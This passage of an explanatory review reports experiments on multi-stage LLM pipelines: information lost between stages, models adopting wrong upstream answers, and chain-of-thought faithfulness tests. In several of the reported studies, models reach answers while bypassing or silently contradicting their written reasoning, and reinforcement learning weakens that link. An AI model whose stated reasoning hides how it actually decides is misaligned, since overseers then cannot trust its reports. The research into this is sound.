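The experiments covered 21 models from nine organisations, with 200 problems per test from GSM-Hard or MATH-500, a set of harder maths problems. The largest tax in the main comparisons was 40.5 points, for gemma-3-12B on MATH-500. It solved 15.0% of problems in the strict four-stage pipeline, 55.5% in the full one and 79.5% in a single call. Twenty of the models ran the four-stage pipeline at the standard output limit, and the tax was clearly above zero for 17 of them on MATH-500 and 16 on GSM-Hard.

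Newer models also lost accuracy. On MATH-500, the tax was 37.0 points for gemma-4-12B, 22.5 for gpt-oss-20B and 10.0 for Granite-4.1-8B. Gemma-4-12B solved 86.5% of these problems in one call but only 45.0% in its strict pipeline.

The tax depends heavily on what a stage is instructed to pass on. Bu and colleagues call a handover between stages lossy if the sending stage has to condense its input. In their main comparisons, the tax averaged 15.2 points when the first stage condensed its input and 3.9 points when it restated the problem more fully.

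They then changed only the first stage's instructions in a three-stage pipeline. When gemma-3-12B was asked to list "the numerical quantities given and exactly what is asked", the tax on MATH-500 was 36.5 points. When it was also asked to keep "every relationship stated between them", the tax fell to 7.0 points. The added phrase lowered the tax for all nine models tested on MATH-500 and for three of the four tested on GSM-Hard. In the pens example, it would turn the bare list into something like "12 boxes, 8 pens in each box, $3 per pen, 25% off that price".

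Writing in prose also helped gemma-3-12B. Its tax was 11.5 points when its prose condensed the problem and 4.5 when its prose kept the relationships. But these numbers depend on the exact wording of the instructions. Removing the mathematical vocabulary from every stage's instructions cut the condensed list's tax by 11.5 to 35 points on each of the seven models that had that tax. In a four-stage version, though, similar rewording left the tax in place on four of five models.

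A partial copy of the problem may help a later stage a lot or hardly at all. On GSM-Hard, showing later stages half of the problem's words recovered almost none of the tax on three models, and showing three quarters recovered only 15–40%. In the fault experiment, half of the words gave Qwen3-14B nearly half of the full gain.

Information loss and error propagation can occur in the same pipeline, and re-grounding reduces both. In the four-stage fault experiment, re-grounding raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy by 39 points with the fault and by 30 points without it, so much of the improvement may have been unrelated to the injected error. The result for Phi-4 is clearer, because its accuracy rose by 39 points with the fault and barely changed without it. In a three-stage pipeline, Qwen3-14B's accuracy also rose only with the fault, by 43 points.

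### Re-ground the step after the loss

When only one stage can see the original problem again, a later stage can be a better choice than an early one, even though more of the pipeline depends on the early one. Bu and colleagues tested this with a pipeline whose second stage condensed the problem before the third stage solved it. On MATH-500 with gemma-3-12B, re-grounding the second stage (showing it the original problem again) lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, while re-grounding the third raised it by 23.5 points, nearly as much as re-grounding every stage (25.0).

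Re-grounding the third stage, after the loss, worked better than re-grounding the second stage, before it, on all seven models and both benchmarks. On MATH-500, re-grounding the second stage was worse than doing nothing on all seven models, though only by 0.5 to 7 points. This makes sense because anything the second stage takes from the problem still has to pass through its condensed message, while the third stage can get the missing facts directly from the problem.

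When the loss came earlier, between the first and second stages, re-grounding the second stage helped about as much as re-grounding the third. A developer who knows which handover loses information can re-ground any later stage, but these results don't show which one is best.

It is also hard to predict from the prompts which stage a lossy handover will hurt. Before running a new pipeline, Bu and colleagues committed to the prediction that a lossy handover would hurt a stage that may only write down an expression, but not one that may reason step by step. The pipeline contained both kinds of stage, and the prediction failed. For gemma-3-12B, re-grounding the stage that could reason gained 46 points, while re-grounding the other gained 9. Being allowed to reason is of little use to a stage if it lacks the facts it needs. Bu and colleagues therefore recommend re-grounding one stage at a time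 and measuring the change.

Where a single call beat the strict pipeline by more than 5 points, re-grounding every stage typically recovered 63% of the gap. The full pipeline still did worse than the single call on average. There is little evidence from outside maths. On a task of joining the last letters of words, the gap between the single call and the strict pipeline was smaller than on MATH-500 in all four comparisons, but these covered only two models.

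### Correcting an answer after its source is gone

In these experiments, nobody told the later stages where the mistake was. *Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) tested whether pointing to the mistake helps when the original figures are missing. In one problem, 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2 cost $46 in total. Kwon plants the false claim that the pens come to $27, so the model arrives at $55. A new session then receives only a short note about the first session and a correction such as "the pens subtotal is wrong, recheck that", which doesn't give the right figure.

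When the note kept the wrong total but left out the prices and quantities, Llama-3.1-8B and Grok 4.3 never recovered the right answer. When it kept the prices and quantities but left out the total, Llama recovered the answer in 99% of trials and Grok in all of them. Padding the total-only note until it was at least as long as the other made no difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 also never recovered the answer from the total-only note, and always recovered it from the note with the prices and quantities.

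A model can't recompute a total from figures it doesn't have, which Kwon says follows from the definitions. Models differ in whether they then decline to answer or repeat the wrong total. Four of the eight models gave wrong answers more often when the note kept the wrong total than when it was empty. Grok, for example, always declined with an empty note but gave the wrong total 57% of the time when the note contained it. The other four models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, declined in both cases.

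That caution disappeared when the output format required a number. GPT-5.4 then returned the old wrong total 72% of the time, Opus 85% and Sonnet 100%. When the note was empty, the forced guesses never matched that total. A synthesis step often has to return an answer in a fixed format, so it may have no way to report that a sub-answer is wrong and can't be recomputed.

Results on logic puzzles were less clear-cut because the notes sometimes preserved a useful clue. After the correction, Grok recovered 42–50% of answers from notes that had lost most of their source, compared with 12% from an empty note. Llama recovered at most 16%, no better than its rate with an empty note. A stronger model can therefore recover more answers if some of the evidence survives.

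Keeping only part of the source can create a new error. When a note was too short to hold all the purchases, Opus added up the ones included and presented the result as the full total in all 96 trials. When the note also had a line giving the number of original items that remained, Opus flagged the gap or declined to answer in 94 of 96 trials, but the line had little effect on Llama.

Kwon also ran a chain of eight purchases in which each step received a 200-character note from the step before. When the notes kept the conclusion, a wrong subtotal at the first step made about seven of the eight running totals wrong for both Llama and Sonnet. A correction at the end never recovered the true total. Notes that kept the source worked for short chains but failed by eight purchases, because the source no longer fitted in the note.

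### Having the evidence and keeping the wrong answer

A model can have all the source data and still follow an error that appears with it. In Kwon's arithmetic test, Llama recovered only 61% of answers when the note contained all the prices and quantities along with the false subtotal and the wrong total, but it did much better when the note left out those two figures.

Bu and colleagues found the same difficulty when they showed all three later stages the original problem and replaced the faulty message with an uninformative line. Phi-4's accuracy rose from 58.3% to 79.2% and Llama's from 36.7% to 49.2%, so with the problem in view, these models did better with no earlier result than with a wrong one. Neither Qwen model showed a detectable difference.

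The replacement line was shorter than the faulty message, so Bu and colleagues also tried meaningless filler as long as the message. Phi-4 scored 82.5% with the filler, again much better than with the faulty message. Llama no longer did detectably better, and Qwen3-14B did worse with the filler (40.8%) than with the faulty message (60.0%). Bu and colleagues take this as evidence that Qwen3-14B was using something in the faulty message, but the long filler may itself have lowered the score, since the model had scored 57.5% with the short line.

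The failure was more striking in one of their tests outside maths, which involved following moves around a grid. Without the fault, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 made no mistakes. With it, they got only 22.5% and 5.8% right, even though the problem was visible to all three later stages, which therefore had everything needed to solve it.

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, tested whether a model still answers correctly after seeing another model's draft answer. The receiving model also had its own evidence, such as retrieved passages or a description of a database, and they first checked which questions it could answer from that evidence alone. Across five receiving models and five benchmarks, adding the draft turned 297 of 2,667 correct answers (11.1%) into wrong ones. The rate reached 32% for one combination of model and benchmark. The total includes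 questions where the draft was right, so the rate for wrong drafts alone is presumably higher.

In 77 of the 82 cases examined closely, the second model adopted the draft's specific wrong answer. Letting it answer before seeing the draft didn't prevent this, and neither did labelling the draft as unverified. A general warning helped somewhat, but telling the model exactly where the error was helped most. Pointing to the wrong place didn't help at all.

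Removing every draft is not a good solution either. On three benchmarks, it raised accuracy by 2 to 11 points when the draft was wrong and lowered it by 21 to 25 points when the draft was right. Removing drafts selectively requires a fairly reliable way to detect bad ones. For selective removal to break even, 66% of the removed drafts would have to be wrong on one benchmark and 94% on another.

In longer tasks, the agent first has to notice that something is wrong. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with agents that operate a desktop computer, including GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K3. They collected failed runs and located the mistake that caused each failure. These were natural errors, such as choosing records from the wrong year. Agents then continued from points up to 25 steps after the mistake, with access to the task and the recent history but no warning.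 Most errors stayed hidden for at least three steps, with a median of 17.

Across six starting points, six agents noticed at most 44.0% of the errors and, even with three attempts, completed at most 25.5% of the tasks. Kimi-K3 noticed no more than 18.5% of the errors in its own failed runs, although it can complete 66.9% of the simpler source tasks from a clean start. That comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the recovery tasks usually combine several source tasks and come only from runs that had already failed.

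Training on examples of recovery helped. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 8,577 runs that began with an unnoticed mistake and ended with the task completed. The share of errors the model noticed rose from 19.9% to 35.2%, though it still missed nearly two thirds of them. Its average score for completing parts of the task rose from 5.0% to 16.1%.

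## Do models base the final answer on the sub-answers they are given?

An experimenter can test whether the pen pipeline's total of $216 depends on its count of 96 by changing the count to 86, leaving the question unchanged, and rerunning the last step. If the step uses the count correctly, it will return $193.50. If it still returns $216, it is getting the total some other way, probably from the question. If it returns something else, such as $190, the edit had an effect but the step combined the numbers incorrectly.

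This is the intervention test. An experimenter who re-runs only the last step learns about that step alone. It is also possible to re-run every step after the edit, which *Project Ariadne* (2026) writes roughly as

*a*\* = *f*(*q*, *s*₁, …, *s*ₖ′, *s*ₖ₊₁\*, …, *s*ₙ\*)

Here *q* is the question, *s*ₖ′ is the edited step, and the asterisks mark everything the system regenerates. This version shows how the whole pipeline responds to the edit, but an unchanged answer is harder to interpret because a regenerated step may have corrected the mistake before it reached the last step.

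### Planting mistakes in the reasoning

In 2023, Radhakrishnan and colleagues used the second version on 1,200 multiple-choice questions, 300 from each of their four benchmarks. The model first answered each question with written reasoning. In a separate prompt, the same model rewrote one step to contain a mistake. It then regenerated the later steps and answered the question again from the altered reasoning. They repeated this for three randomly chosen steps per question and counted how often the final answer changed.

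"Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning" compares ordinary chain of thought and factored decomposition with an intermediate method, chain-of-thought decomposition, in which the model writes sub-questions and answers them in one continuous text.

| Method | Accuracy without a planted mistake | Final answers changed by a planted mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% |
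| Chain-of-thought decomposition | 85.6% | 28.7% |
| Factored decomposition | 81.8% | 33.6% |

Writing the reasoning as sub-questions and sub-answers tripled the effect of a mistake and lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. Moving the sub-questions into separate contexts raised sensitivity by another 5 points and lowered accuracy by nearly 4 points. Some of that increase in sensitivity may come from the final prompt, which told the model to defer to the sub-answers.

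Even with factored decomposition, about two thirds of the planted mistakes left the final answer unchanged. Some of these must be due to masking, where the correct answer is the same with or without the mistake. For example, one question is whether The Shins formed before Paramore, and the sub-answers are 1996 and 2004. The answer is still yes if 1996 is changed to 1999, so a model that followed the sub-answers perfectly would appear to have ignored the edit. The test also counts any change of answer as a sign of reliance, even if the new answer doesn't follow from the mistake.

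Two other tests ranked the methods differently. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues cut the reasoning short instead of corrupting it, chain-of-thought decomposition was barely more sensitive than chain of thought (11.7 against 10.8 on their scale), while factored decomposition scored 20.5. In the other test, they added a user's wrong guess to the question, and accuracy fell by 21.3 points with chain of thought, 29.1 with chain-of-thought decomposition and 9.2 with factored decomposition. So asking sub-questions gave no protection against the wrong guess unless the model answered them in separate contexts, which reduced the drop. All of these results come from one 2023 model.

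### Edits with one right response

Because a fixed function determines the decision in their tasks, Somov and colleagues could check whether each new decision was the implied one. They tested 12 open-weight models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3, Falcon 3 and Gemma 2 families, ranging from 1.7 to 235 billion parameters, and switched off Qwen's built-in reasoning mode. The four benchmarks were:

| Benchmark | Intermediate result the model writes | Decision that follows from it | Typical edit |
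|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem (grading chemistry answers) | True/false checklist | Number of items marked true | Flip an item |
| AVeriTeC (checking real claims) | True/false answers to 1–7 sub-questions | Supported or refuted | Flip sub-answers |
| TabFact (checking statements against a table) | A formal query | Result of running the query | Swap a column or operator |
| CRUXEval (predicting what Python code returns) | Value of each variable, line by line | The return value | Change a variable's value |

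*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) is closest to the pipelines described so far because its intermediate result is a list of sub-answers. It contains 4,568 claims that professional fact-checkers had examined, and annotators broke each check into questions and answers. Somov and colleagues used 178 claims with yes/no sub-questions.

One claim in the dataset is that police arrested a married couple in Florida for selling fake golden tickets to heaven. The sub-question asks whether the arrest happened. Suppose, for illustration, that the prompt also contains an explanation tracing the story to a satirical website. The test would then go like this:

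1. The model reads the claim, the sub-question and the explanation. It marks the sub-question false and gives the verdict "refuted", which agrees with its checklist.
2. The experimenters change false to true. They leave the claim and the explanation as they were, and present the edited checklist as the beginning of the model's own reply.
3. The model completes the reply with a new verdict. The edited checklist implies "supported". If the model writes "refuted" again, it has relied on the explanation or on what it already knew.

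The faithful verdict in step 3 is factually wrong.

Each model gets three scores. Let *m* be the intermediate result the model wrote and *y* its decision. Let *m*\* be the edited result and *y*\* the decision that came after it. As before, *C* is the fixed function.

- **Agreement before the edit** is the share of items with *C*(*m*) = *y*.
- **Agreement after the edit** is the share with *C*(*m*\*) = *y*\*.
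- **Agreement both times** is the share that meets both conditions.

The gap is the share of items where the model's decision matched the intermediate result at first but stopped matching after the experimenters changed that result. In the example, a model that wrote "refuted" both times would add one item to the gap.

### How often the decision followed

Across the 12 models, the gap averaged about 18 points on RiceChem and about 24 points on both AVeriTeC and CRUXEval. The table gives the three scores for four of the models.

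| Model | RiceChem: before / after / both | AVeriTeC: before / after / both | CRUXEval: before / after / both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-3 7B | 76% / 72% / 55% | 87% / 83% / 76% | 46% / 34% / 29% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 63% / 71% / 52% | 72% / 41% / 31% | 55% / 35% / 30% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 70% / 77% / 64% | 81% / 74% / 59% | 60% / 47% / 43% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 83% / 83% / 70% | 45% / 12% / 10% | 74% / 16% / 15% |

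Agreement before the edit is a poor predictor of agreement after it. On AVeriTeC, Qwen-3 8B and Llama-3.1 70B were 9 points apart before the edit and 33 points apart after it.

The largest Qwen model's AVeriTeC scores are hard to trust. Its verdicts were right only 40% of the time, even though there were only two options, and its accuracy fell almost to zero with more forceful prompts. It may often have failed to give a verdict in the required form. Leaving this model out lowers the average AVeriTeC gap to 23 points.

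Gaps on TabFact were mostly smaller, but this isn't encouraging, because many models' decisions rarely matched their own queries even before the experimenters changed them. Qwen-3 8B's decisions matched 28% of the time. After the experimenters replaced or altered the query, agreement rose to 49%, about what guessing between true and false would achieve.

The most striking failure was on CRUXEval. In one of the paper's examples, a function adds 1 to its input to get *y*, then doubles *y*. For an input of 3, the correct trace gives *y* as 4, and the function returns 8. The experimenters change *y* to 7 in the trace, which implies a return value of 14. A model that answers 8 has used the code instead of the edited trace. Qwen3-235B-A22B's answers matched its own traces 74% of the time but matched the edited ones only about 16% of the time.

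Within the Qwen family, the smallest model stayed at 26%, while the 4-billion-parameter model fell from 48% to 22%. Size does not fully explain these differences, since Llama-3.1 70B fell only from 60% to 47%.

### Errors are easier to put in than to take out

Somov and colleagues edited the model's intermediate result, adding an error if it was right and replacing it with the correct one if it was wrong.

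Two examples come from Qwen-3 8B grading answers about the energy needed to strip electrons from silicon. In the first, the model correctly marked seven of eight checklist items true and gave a grade of 7. When the experimenters changed one of those items to false, it gave a 6. In the second, the model marked too many items true for a weak answer and gave it a 6. When given the correct checklist, which had only two true items, it gave a 2.

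Both edits took effect here, but overall the models followed errors more often than corrections. The difference was clearest on RiceChem and smallest on AVeriTeC. Falcon models followed errors more often on every benchmark compared, while the direction varied for Llama models. Following errors more often is a problem for a teacher who edits a checklist to fix a grade, because corrections are the edits that most need to take effect.

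The two results aren't directly comparable, however. The errors went into items the model had handled correctly, and the corrections went into items it had got wrong, which were probably harder. A correction can also change more entries than an error does, as in the silicon examples, where the error changed one entry and the correction changed two.

### Difficulty calculating, or ignoring the sub-answers?

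A model might fail to follow an edited checklist because it can't work out what the checklist implies. To test this, Somov and colleagues gave the final calculation to an ordinary program. The model had to copy its intermediate result into a call to the program, for example as a list of true and false values, and the program's output became the final decision. After editing the checklist, they checked whether the call contained the edited values.

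The gap fell below 3 points for most combinations of model and benchmark, and to 3 points or less for every model on AVeriTeC. On RiceChem it was at most 2 points for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It stayed at 26 points for Gemma-2 2B and 18 for Falcon-3 3B, which had trouble writing the call correctly. Telling models more firmly to follow the checklist reduced the gap far less.

Somov and colleagues take this result as evidence that most of the gap came from difficulty with the calculation. For CRUXEval, they argue instead that capable models were bypassing the trace and working out the answer from the code, and that the program prevented this.

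The tool experiment doesn't show which of these explanations is correct, because it changes two things. The program does the calculation, and the model no longer has a place to write its own answer. Either change could close the gap, so the other scores are more informative.

If the problem is calculation, mismatches should be about as common before the edit as after it, because counting seven true checklist entries is no easier than counting six. The stronger models on RiceChem showed this pattern. Qwen-3 32B agreed with its checklist on 85% of items before the edit and 86% after it, but only 75% of items matched both before and after. About 10% of items therefore matched only before the edit, and 11% only after. The edit didn't make the model less consistent overall, so the 10-point gap between 85% and 75% looks like ordinary counting slips that fell on different items each time.

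The second silicon example also contains such a slip. The model's original checklist had four true items, but the model gave a grade of 6, and the paper mistakenly treats 6 as the grade that follows from the checklist.

Smaller models showed a different pattern on RiceChem, where Gemma-2 2B's agreement fell from 58% to 36% and Qwen-3 1.7B's from 44% to 26%. In some of the cases where they agreed earlier, they may have judged the student's answer directly and arrived at the same grade as the checklist.

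The calculation explanation doesn't fit the largest Qwen model's results on CRUXEval. About 59% of its items matched only before the edit and 1% only after, but the edit didn't make the calculation harder. For example, doubling 7 is no harder than doubling 4. This model was also the most accurate of the 12 at predicting what the code returned, and it could read the code well enough to do without the trace.

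Bypassing also seems the better explanation for AVeriTeC, where the calculation involves at most seven true/false answers. Qwen-3 32B's agreement fell from 85% to 60%. Somov and colleagues suggest that models tend not to revise a verdict they have already chosen. But the prompt with the edited checklist contained no earlier verdict, so the model must have reached the old one again from the claim and the explanations. The 11 models tested both ways could reach verdicts without a checklist, averaging 82% accuracy, compared with 61% when they had to fill one in first.

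Mismatches might also arise because it is unclear how to combine several sub-answers. The fixed instructions require the verdict to be based on the checklist but don't include a rule for combining the answers, although the prompt includes worked examples. In the original dataset, combining the evidence can take judgement. Schlichtkrull and colleagues describe a claim that 50% of a group had been vaccinated by 1 February, for which the evidence shows 33% the day before. An annotator could reject the claim because such a jump is unlikely, even though no sub-answer contradicts it. This ambiguity would cause mismatches before the edit too, so it can't easily explain a large drop afterwards.

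Accuracy also suggests that calculation errors are not the main problem. A program that never miscalculates should make the final answers better or at least no worse. Average accuracy was nearly unchanged on RiceChem (28% without the program and 29% with it) but fell from 59% to 50% on AVeriTeC, from 49% to 28% on TabFact and from 40% to 30% on CRUXEval. Badly formed calls to the program may explain some of the drop. The rest is what one would expect if models had been getting right answers by ignoring their own faulty intermediate results, while the program used those results as given.

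Removing the original input after the edit would be a more direct test. If a model then follows the edited checklist, it can do the calculation, and its failures with the input present are due to bypassing. Recording which wrong answer the model gives would also help. In the Python example, an answer of 8 suggests bypassing, while 13 suggests an arithmetic slip.

### Reasoning models

The models in these experiments went almost straight from the intermediate result to the decision. Reasoning models write out their thinking first, which gives them more chance to notice a flawed step and to solve the problem again.

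In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 7,186 items from seven kinds of task. For each item, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a particular wrong answer. They placed this argument at the start of the model's thinking, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. They compared the result with a run without the inserted argument and kept only items where the flawed argument contradicted the model's original reasoning.

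They then used o3 to judge which answer the thinking, the explanation and the final answer each supported. An item counts as faithful if it meets two conditions:

- In both runs, the text supports the same answer all the way through, or says what was wrong with the earlier reasoning when it changes position.
- The inserted argument changed the conclusion of the thinking or the final answer.

A correction therefore satisfies the first condition only if the model states it openly. But under the second condition as written, a model still counts as unfaithful if it immediately rejects the flawed argument, explains why, and returns to its original reasoning and answer, because these are the same as in the untouched run. The score therefore doesn't measure how often models follow the argument they are given, and some responses counted as failures may be what a user would want.

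By this measure, 49.7% of the outputs were unfaithful. Most failures were breaks in consistency after the insertion, so immediate open corrections can't explain most of them. Qwen3-32B was faithful on 73% of items, gpt-oss-120b on 28% and Magistral-Small on 26%. Larger models were not reliably more faithful. Qwen3 improved from 42% to 73% between 8 and 32 billion parameters, but gpt-oss fell from 32% to 28% between 20 and 120 billion.

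The models also failed in different places. Gpt-oss and Magistral-Small often abandoned the flawed argument as soon as they took over, without identifying its flaw. Qwen models and the smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output more often failed later, between the end of the thinking and the explanation or answer.

Faithfulness was lowest on code generation (24%) and mathematics (28%) and highest on legal questions (70%). Han and colleagues suggest that a model has to fix an error in maths or code before it can reach a workable answer, which encourages silent correction, whereas a legal question often has several defensible lines of argument. After they allowed for differences between models and tasks, the correlation between accuracy and faithfulness was 0.09, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

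How much a model relies on its written reasoning can vary with the combination of model and task. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model depended on its reasoning for school maths problems, while a Gemma model became more accurate on a logic benchmark when researchers corrupted its reasoning.

### When the model can explain before it answers

Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, studied the step from finished thinking to final answer, which is the closest parallel to a synthesis step. They changed the conclusion of a model's completed thinking draft in one of two ways. The direct edit added a sentence stating that another option was correct. The plausible edit added a justification for the other option, written by GPT-4o-mini.

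Six open-weight reasoning models then answered from the edited drafts. In one condition they could write an explanation first, and in the other they had to answer immediately. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very hard science questions, and from 88 simpler factual questions in MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. The table shows how often three models built on the base model Qwen2.5-32B gave a final answer that matched the edited conclusion.

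| Model and questions | Direct edit: explains first | Direct edit: answers immediately | Plausible edit: explains first | Plausible edit: answers immediately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-32B, hard science | 17% | 40% | 43% | 63% |
| OR1, hard science | 15% | 24% | 28% | 54% |
| QwQ, hard science | 17% | 12% | 21% | 28% |
| R1-32B, simple facts | 74% | 71% | 90% | 92% |
| OR1, simple facts | 42% | 37% | 59% | 60% |
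| QwQ, simple facts | 10% | 13% | 12% | 19% |

On the hard science questions, models matched the edited conclusion more often when they had to answer immediately, in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and edit. When they wrote an explanation first, they often attempted the question again instead of summarizing the draft. On the simple factual questions, answering immediately lowered the match as often as it raised it.

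These numbers probably understate how far the models rely on their drafts. Each draft still contained all the reasoning for the original answer, with only a one-sentence reversal at the end, so a model that keeps the original answer may be following most of the draft. A synthesis step would face a similar conflict if it were given the full working for 96 pens followed by "so there are 86". If it is given only the sub-answer 86, without any working, it has less reason within the sub-answers themselves to reject it.

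Xiong and colleagues also inserted misleading steps earlier in the drafts, for example by restating the answer choices with their letters shifted. They counted a response as faithful if the model either rejected the step and kept its conclusion, or accepted the step and changed its conclusion to match. On the hard science questions, the six models averaged between 46% and 58% faithful responses. R1-32B responded faithfully to shifted letters 46% of the time when the step was worded as a continuation of the reasoning, but 63% when it was worded as a second look at the question.

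### The effect of reinforcement learning

Both studies of reasoning models found that reinforcement learning, which here rewards a model mainly for reaching correct final answers, can weaken the link between reasoning and answer. Xiong and colleagues could test this fairly directly, because OR1 is R1-32B after further training of this kind. Averaged over the four conditions in the table, the share of answers that matched the edited conclusion fell after the extra training from 41% to 30% on hard science questions and from 82% to 50% on simple factual ones. The two models scored about the same on the misleading steps inserted earlier in the draft, so the extra training mainly affected the step from draft to answer.

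Han and colleagues found that adding reinforcement learning after training on worked examples lowered faithfulness in two 7-billion-parameter models, from 60% to 46% for MiMo and from 61% to 51% for Olmo 3. Applying it to MiMo's base model without the worked examples made almost no difference (59% before and after), so reinforcement learning doesn't always lower faithfulness. The researchers point out that rewarding the final answer doesn't reward reasoning that is consistent with that answer.

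Neither study tested a pipeline. Both edited the model's own thinking, whereas a synthesis step usually receives the sub-answers in its prompt, and models may treat the two differently. Han and colleagues saw signs of this when they tried to extend their test to closed models, whose thinking they could not edit. They put the flawed argument in the conversation instead, and the models often mistook it for something the user had written.

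## What do models do when told to follow sub-answers that may be wrong?

A model may not follow a no-correction instruction, so experimenters have to measure the instruction's effect as they would for any other change to the pipeline. Suppose the synthesis prompt lists 86 pens at $2.25 each and adds "use these sub-answers as given, even if they look wrong". The model might still return the real total, $216. It might partly comply, giving $193.50 and then adding that the real total is $216. It might also apply the instruction too broadly and produce a total even when the price sub-answer is an error message.

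### Three strengths of instruction

Somov and colleagues tested three prompts on their 12 open-weight models. The standard prompt doesn't mention edits to the intermediate result. The detailed prompt warns that someone may have altered it and tells the model to prefer it wherever it contradicts the original input. The strongest prompt calls the intermediate result the ultimate truth, tells the model to prefer it over common sense and world knowledge as well, and adds that only compliance counts.

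The table shows how often the final decisions of two 8-billion-parameter models matched the intermediate result before and after the edit. The last column gives the results of extra training.

| Model and benchmark | Standard prompt | Detailed prompt | Strongest prompt | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B, RiceChem (grading) | 52% | 62% | 63% | 73% |
| Qwen-3 8B, AVeriTeC (fact-checking) | 31% | 31% | 21% | 29% |
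| Qwen-3 8B, TabFact (tables) | 19% | 18% | 19% | 26% |
| Qwen-3 8B, CRUXEval (code) | 30% | 30% | 30% | 37% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, RiceChem | 27% | 21% | 17% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, AVeriTeC | 26% | 28% | 35% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, TabFact | 17% | 9% | 9% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, CRUXEval | 22% | 25% | 25% | 34% |

The same sentences made Qwen better at grading and worse at fact-checking, and had the opposite effects on Llama.

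The instruction was already in the prompt when the model filled in its own checklist, and it changed those runs too, so some of the losses don't come from ignoring the edits. On RiceChem, Llama's agreement with the edited checklist rose from 28% to 31%, but its agreement with the unedited one fell from 35% to 28%, and fewer items matched both times. On AVeriTeC, Qwen-3 8B's agreement with its own unedited checklist fell from 72% to 44%, possibly because it stopped giving verdicts in the required form, as the largest Qwen model probably did.

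Somov and colleagues conclude that stronger instructions bring only limited and inconsistent improvements. That is true of the two 8-billion-parameter models, but three larger ones responded much more clearly on AVeriTeC:

| Model | Matches its own checklist, standard prompt | Matches the edited checklist: standard | Detailed | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 14B | 86% | 57% | 61% | 73% |
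| Qwen-3 32B | 85% | 60% | 69% | 84% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 81% | 74% | 79% | 85% |

With the strongest prompt, Qwen-3 32B followed edited checklists about as often as it followed its own. Stronger wording doesn't make it easier to combine a few true/false answers, so the model had probably been able to follow the edits all along but relied on the explanations instead.

No wording had this effect on code. Qwen3-235B-A22B, the largest model, matched the edited trace about 16% of the time with each of the three prompts. Even when told the trace was the ultimate truth, the model apparently still worked out the answer from the code.

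### Training a model to follow edits

The training in the last column of the first table used direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the other. Here, the preferred response gave the decision that followed from the edited result, and the other kept the original decision.

Training did better than the strongest prompt in seven of the eight rows, but some of the gains are less convincing than they look. Llama's 34% on CRUXEval is an average of three training runs with a standard deviation of 14 points, mostly because the model sometimes broke the output format. On AVeriTeC, training raised Qwen's accuracy from 63% to 92% and its agreement with its own checklist from 72% to 93%, but did not make it better at following edits, which the training pairs were meant to teach.

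### Permission to fix mistakes

Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues instead tell the model, in the merge prompt, that it can fix mistakes in the sub-solutions. The model recursively splits a problem into smaller ones, stopping when it judges a problem simple enough to solve directly. If one sub-problem needs the answer to another, the model writes a label such as "P-1" in place of that answer, and the program fills it in once it is available. The model then merges the answers level by level, up to the original problem.

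The experiment used Llama 3 70B. One task was to take the letter at a given position in each word of a list and join the letters with spaces. The table shows the accuracy of each step when the prompts contained only examples from other kinds of tasks. The model always split the list correctly.

| Words in the list | Sub-problems solved correctly | Merges done correctly | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
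| 5 | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| 10 | 93% | 99% | 85% |
| 20 | 92% | 96% | 71% |
| 50 | 92% | 93% | 42% |
| 70 | 93% | 85% | 28% |
| 90 | 90% | 81% | 11% |

On the 10-word lists, the model seems to have hardly ever used its permission to fix mistakes. Each problem took four calls, which is consistent with one split, two sub-problems and one merge. If 93% of the 200 sub-answers were right, 14 were wrong, so at least 86 of the 100 problems had two right sub-answers. The final answer was right in 85. Almost every wrong sub-answer therefore seems to have reached the final answer, even though the model had the original list when merging. The 99% for merging must then measure how well the model combined the sub-answers it was given, whether or not they were right.

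The merge prompt may be part of the reason. According to it, the final solution often only requires transforming the sub-solutions, and none of the prompt's worked examples includes a correction. A wrong letter also doesn't stand out in a list of letters.

The successful recoveries, by contrast, come from sub-problems with missing data, such as an instruction to reverse a list that arrived without the list. The merge step then re-solves the original problem. Permission may therefore help mainly when a sub-answer is obviously broken. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues don't count the recoveries. They also report no run without the permission, so we can't tell whether the model would have recovered anyway.

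### Wrong instructions about code

A coding model faces a similar conflict when a developer tells it to change the wrong part of a program. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (Jaiswal, Divy et al., 2026) gave five models 538 short Python programs that each contained a bug. One instruction described the real bug, while another confidently placed it in a different part of the program and told the model what to change there. One program crashed when it called a method whose name was misspelt in the definition, but the wrong instruction said the bug was in the code for turning right. Qwen3-Coder rewrote that code, and the program then passed 5 of its 99 tests.

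The table shows how often each model produced a program that passed every test. GPT-5.3 Codex ran with reasoning set to low, and the other models ran with reasoning off.

| Model | Right instruction | Wrong instruction | Programs fixed only with the right instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 96% | 85% | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 60% | 175 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 90% | 66% | 147 |
| GLM-5 | 87% | 56% | 187 |
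| Qwen3-Coder | 74% | 58% | 118 |

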